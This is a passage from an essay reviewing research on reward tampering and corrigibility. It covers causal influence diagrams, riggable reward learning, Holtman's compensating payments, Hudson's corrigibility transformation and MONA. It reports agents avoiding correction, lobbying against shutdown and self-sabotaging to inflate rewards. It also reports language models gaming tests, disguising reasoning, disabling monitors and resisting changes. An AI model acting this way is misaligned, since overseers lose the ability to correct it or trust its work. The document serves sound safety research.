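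A more direct approach is to ask people what influence they would accept. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed an AI that actively tries to influence its users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent this preference, since its reward functions score actions and their results but not changes from one reward function to another. Including such preferences would help distinguish a Diana who has asked for nudges from one who hasn't. But an assistant could also change people's views on influence, so it would matter when the designer asked.

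### When the reward is the machine's own

Carroll and colleagues write about people, but much of their analysis also applies to a machine that can change its own reward function. The hedonistic chess program scores each future moment by the reward function it will have at that moment, while the realistic one scores its whole future by its initial reward function, so they fail in the same ways as the systems that deal with Bob.

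Unanimous improvement becomes nearly useless as a standard when a program has free access to its own code. It requires a change to be an improvement under every reward function the agent could come to have, and such a program could come to have any reward function, including the exact reverse of its original. If a chess program improved its play from 0.6 to 0.7 per step, the reversed function would score the change as a fall from 0.4 to 0.3, so the standard would rule out getting better at chess. To avoid this, the designer would have to exclude some reward functions, which means deciding for herself which ones should count.

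Natural drift is easier to measure in a machine than in a person. Nobody can observe how Bob would have developed without the system, and for a recommender that always has to show something, it isn't clear what "without the system" means. But a designer can run an unchanged copy of a machine next to one that modifies itself, as Das and colleagues did with their assistants. The comparison shows what the modification changed, but not whether the change was good.

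The biggest difference is whose opinion has authority. Diana's wish to be left alone matters even if the trainer is right that she would feel better after exercise, because it is her life. A designer who ignores that wish may wrong Diana. A chess program that has set its utility to 1 assigns the maximum utility to every result, and its designer can disregard those ratings without wronging anyone. She built the program to play good chess, so she can use that purpose as the privileged reward. The main objection to privileged reward, that someone has to decide what is good for another person, doesn't apply to a tool.

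If the machine's welfare counted, the designer would owe some consideration to how the machine fared after a change. She still wouldn't have to accept the machine's approval as settling whether the change was good, any more than we have to accept the judgment of someone who has taken the contentment pill. A high reward isn't good evidence of welfare either, as the case of Olds's rats suggests.

A machine's later assessment can still be useful evidence. Suppose the designer mistakenly rewarded capturing pieces, and a later version of the program reports that this reward leads to lost games. She can look at the games and, if the report is right, correct the reward. The report helps her because she can check it against her own purpose, whatever reward function the program now has.

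A designer can judge the change by what she wants only as long as the system doesn't also change her idea of what she wants. The risk is small for a chess program, because she can count wins. It is greater for an assistant that gives moral or personal advice, since the people who judge it may have spent months talking to it, and even a short conversation can shift moral judgements for two weeks. The designer could reduce the risk by writing down her criteria before she starts using the assistant and asking people who have never used it to apply them.

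## Can a system be built so that it gains nothing by reshaping its reward?

The designer of a chess program can judge any change to it by whether the program still plays good chess. She would rather have a program that makes no harmful changes in the first place, and that lets her correct its reward function if she got it wrong. Researchers have proposed several designs with these aims, most of them based on an analysis of how an agent's actions could affect its reward.

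### Tracing the routes to reward

In their 2019 paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace these routes with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for one of the agent's decisions, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. (The diagrams are still in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).)

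An agent can gain by influencing something only if a causal chain leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even with such a chain, the agent may have nothing to gain. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward whatever happens gains nothing by changing that function.

An ordinary agent that maximises reward could increase its later rewards in two ways. It could change the world, for example by pushing a diamond into a goal area where the reward function counts it, or it could change the reward function to return a higher number. The designer wants the agent to use only the first way.

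Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles hold switches that flip the values of rocks and diamonds between 1 and −1. An ordinary agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

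### Scoring plans by the present reward function

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is for the agent to score every plan by its current reward function, even for steps at which it would have a different one. Changing the reward function then has no direct effect on a plan's score, but it can affect the score indirectly by changing what the agent does later. How the agent responds to a correction depends on whether it takes this indirect effect into account.

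An agent that foresees such changes is the realistic agent from the theory of self-modification, and one that ignores them resembles the ignorant agent. Suppose the grid has two rocks and one diamond. Leaving aside the time spent walking, the agents would value each plan as follows, per step once everything is in place:

| Agent | Avoid the user and collect rocks | Let the user correct the function | Set both values to 1 |
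|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses present function, foresees changes | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Uses present function, ignores changes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent that foresees changes predicts that a correction would make it collect the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. It therefore avoids the user, though it also leaves the switches alone. The agent that ignores changes expects to keep collecting rocks whatever happens. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so if its route passes the user, it gets the correction and starts collecting diamonds.

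This is a trade-off between protecting a goal and accepting correction. The agent that avoids the user would also try to stop a software fault or a thief from changing its reward function, while the agent that accepts the user's correction would not. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Neither agent can use its current reward function to tell a good change from a bad one.

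Ignoring future changes to its reward also makes an agent a poor planner. It might push the diamond into a corner where nobody can get it out, just before the user tells it to collect diamonds. It may also spend many steps filling the goal area with rocks and then have to remove them.

Both designs depend on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. If others can see its reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate, as in Omohundro's examples of revenge and contracts. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function may also make one to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

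Scoring by the present reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Hibbard's solution is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the camera image. An agent that taped up the pictures can work out that they aren't diamonds. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The same trade-off also returns, because an agent that foresees changes to its model of the world may protect that model from updates, since an update could change how the reward function interprets its beliefs.

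### Learning the goal by asking

Designers often can't write down the right reward function, so they have the agent learn it from people. An agent that acts while it learns may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this happens.

Suppose a robot must ask one of two supervisors for its goal and adopts whichever goal it is given. Goal 1 is easy and brings a reward of 10, while goal 2 is hard and brings 1. Supervisor A gives goal 1 nine times in ten, and supervisor B gives it once in ten. The robot's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if it asks A, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if it asks B. So it asks A, even if B has better judgement.

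The robot would even accept a lower reward to ask A. If asking A lowered its reward by 5 units under either goal, doing so would still be worth 4.1, more than 1.9. Yet whichever goal the robot ends up with, it would have been 5 units better off getting that goal from B.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over the possible answers. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the robot's, choosing one course of action when another is certain to be better under every reward function it might learn. Every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some systematic change to the reward functions, such as subtracting the same amount from both goals for asking A.

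An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

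The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts that the agent can't change, and people's answers are just evidence about those facts. Suppose the robot initially gives goal 1 a 50% chance of being right. It knows that A names goal 1 in 98% of cases when that is right and in 82% when it isn't, which still averages 90%. If A names goal 1, the robot's confidence in goal 1 rises only to about 54%, and if A names goal 2, it falls to 10%. Weighted by how often A gives each answer, the average is still 50%. The same would be true of B, so the robot can't expect to make the easy goal more likely by choosing whom to ask.

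Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper's main theorem is a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour. But the equivalent process may make little sense. In the paper's running example, a child asks either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, this process is unriggable. In the uninfluenceable equivalent, when both parents would say "banker", the right goal has to give banking a weight of 1.5 and medicine a weight of −0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't turn a bad learning process into a good one, and the chess program would still try to lose.

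A more practical fix is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in the next hour. The agent can write its own reward, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on.

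The test of this used a small grid with two parents, where money was worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The fixed behaviour was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward for the counterfactual learner |
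|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner knows that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, it counts banking at half its value. An agent that can influence its own learning may therefore choose not to learn.

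The designer of an uninfluenceable learning process must get it right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent which treats corrections as evidence may dismiss a good correction if it misunderstands how people make them. An agent that uses the counterfactual may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the fixed behaviour. Either agent may also have such a strong incentive to gather information that it interrogates people by force.

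Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in an agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable, but which ignores the possibility that someone will change that process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to object.

### Paying the agent for a change of goal

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* proposes compensating the agent for the reward it loses when people correct it. A corrigible agent is one that doesn't resist correction by authorised people. In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car brings a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always brings 1. The agent can make 10 cars per step, or make 9 and spend the rest of its effort lobbying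 people to press the button earlier or later.

Without a compensating reward, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever it can. Each step of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car, but it gains the agent extra time at a reward of 20 per step instead of 10. Raising the reward for each electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. The designer would have to set this reward exactly before starting the agent, because the agent would have a reason to lobby over any decision left until later.

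Holtman has the agent calculate the balance itself. When people press the button, it receives a one-off reward:

payment = value of carrying on under the old reward function − value of acting under the new one

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a factory that runs forever, making petrol cars is worth 20 × 10 = 200 and making electric cars is worth 100. The payment makes up the difference of 100, so the agent gets a total of 200 whether or not people press the button. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying however much influence it had.

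The agent still protects its reward function as a whole, including the compensating reward and the rules that apply after the button press. Holtman's design is meant to make the agent accept changes made through the button and resist others. To make the button hard to fake, he suggests having the agent continue with petrol cars only while it receives signed messages from a control centre. The agent could steal the signing key, but designers can make the theft take more effort than it is worth.

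This protection fails in some simulations. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function. In another, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment rule. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press.

Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then refused an offer of 5,004 cars but accepted one of 5,006. With such a large penalty, however, it might devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. Giving up two petrol cars lowers its reward by 4 units, so it would hand them over to anyone whose threat to change its reward function had more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding.

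The compensating reward also distorts the agent's planning. Because it compensates the agent fully for the old goal, the agent plans almost as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, the agent upgraded the petrol assembly line in the last step before the press and never used the upgrade. In another, it did not give up even one car to prevent a fault that would later stop it from making electric cars, so it ended up making nothing. Holtman fixed the second problem with a further penalty for becoming unable to do well after the press.

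The agent may also find a way to inflate the payment, which Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that would wreck electric car production if an agent with only the new reward function ever ran the factory. The real agent has the combined function, so the device never goes off. But the payment depends on what the hypothetical agent would earn. If those earnings fall from 100 to 0, the payment rises from 100 to 200, and pressing the button becomes worth 300 instead of 200. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an early press. The example shows that a rule meant to stop an agent from gaming its reward can create a new way to game it. Holtman gives a more complicated formula that prevents this form of self-sabotage.

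### Making refusal free

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids the payment by giving the agent a way to refuse corrections without losing reward, then rewarding it for not refusing. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but has an even chance of receiving a shutdown signal on the way. A detour to a button that disables the signal reduces its reward by 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under Hudson's goal |
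|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse to shut down | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse to shut down | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

If the agent can refuse shutdown without penalty, the detour gains it nothing. Hudson therefore gives each action the value it would have if the agent refused shutdown, plus a small bonus (here 0.1) for accepting it. The best action is then to go straight to the target and shut down if told to. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and doesn't count later rewards, so it can't raise its reward by changing the reward function afterwards.

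Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs as well as it would with the old one until someone sends a correction, provided, among other conditions, that people treat the agent the same whichever goal it has. But the agent accepts a correction because of its source, whether or not the correction is good. Hudson acknowledges that someone could use the official channel to make a useful system serve private ends, so the designer has to decide who controls that channel. The design also would not deter the agent from blocking corrections if it could do so without giving anything up, because only methods that require some sacrifice lower its reward.

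### Tests on systems that learn

Until recently, evidence for these ideas came mostly from proofs and simulations of perfect planners. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applied scoring by present values to agents that learn by trial and error. When such an agent has a new experience with a surprising reward, it simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies by its present estimate of value, and learns from the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

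In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. Ordinary learners exploited flaws like this in all seven test environments, some of which used simulated robots. Agents that screened their experiences did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the value estimate is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can worsen the forecast policy by no more than 2ε.

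The screening needs extra computation and a set of early experiences free of cheating, from which the agent learns what the task is. If those early experiences taught it the wrong task, the agent could probably reject later experiences that would correct it, as could any agent that protects its goals. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test this possibility or any language models.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. In ordinary training, the reward for the code also reinforces the choice of tests, so the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem.

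MONA trains the model at each step only on that step's reward, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the model's present action to its future rewards. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it wrote better code, judged by a separate, thorough set of tests.

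The overseer must judge whether a step looks sensible, not how it turned out. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to approve them. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary.

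MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems because they think monitoring is enough for now.

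Using a trained program as the overseer is harder than using a perfect one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a grid in which an agent can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. With the best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

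Hudson tested the corrigible goal on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, by describing the goal in their instructions. The models got coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. They learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. When the models were instructed only to pass the tests and were told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the corrigible goal, they did so in 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

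The models still cheated in about 92% of cases under the corrigible goal, slightly more often than before. This is expected from the design, which makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. The test shows that these models can follow a description of the goal, but not that training on such a reward would give them the goal, or that they would keep it when their instructions didn't mention it.

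### Do trained models plan by a reward function at all?

Most of these designs change how an agent scores its plans, but today's language models don't contain a written reward function that they use to choose actions. Africa and Ting's self-grading models, for example, may have learned to inflate their grades without planning to. If a model doesn't choose actions by predicting their reward, removing its incentive to tamper may not change what it does.

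An accident in the loan experiment gives this objection some support. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries, but it still avoided doing so and kept hinting at nationality instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so it seldom produced the summaries that would have earned more reward.

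Hudson replies that a design can work through training even if the model never plans. If accepting a correction always gets slightly more reward than refusing it, training should reinforce acceptance and never reinforce giving up reward to avoid correction. The experiments with MONA support this. The model learned to write easy tests without being given a plan to do so, because ordinary training rewarded it, and it didn't learn to write them when the training changed.

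Everitt and colleagues have a different reason for studying agents that plan well. They want designs that remain safe however capable an agent becomes, and a more capable agent is more likely to find any way of getting extra reward that its designers haven't blocked. They don't settle whether an agent needs to reason about causes to exploit such an opening.

These replies cover only what a model learns from its reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a "character", that character may try to cheat in ways the training never encouraged. The models in Hao and Ho's study resisted changes to whatever they had learned to call "I", although their training dialogues contained no wishes or plans. A better reward function would weaken that resistance only if training put the models in situations where they could resist and rewarded them for accepting the change.
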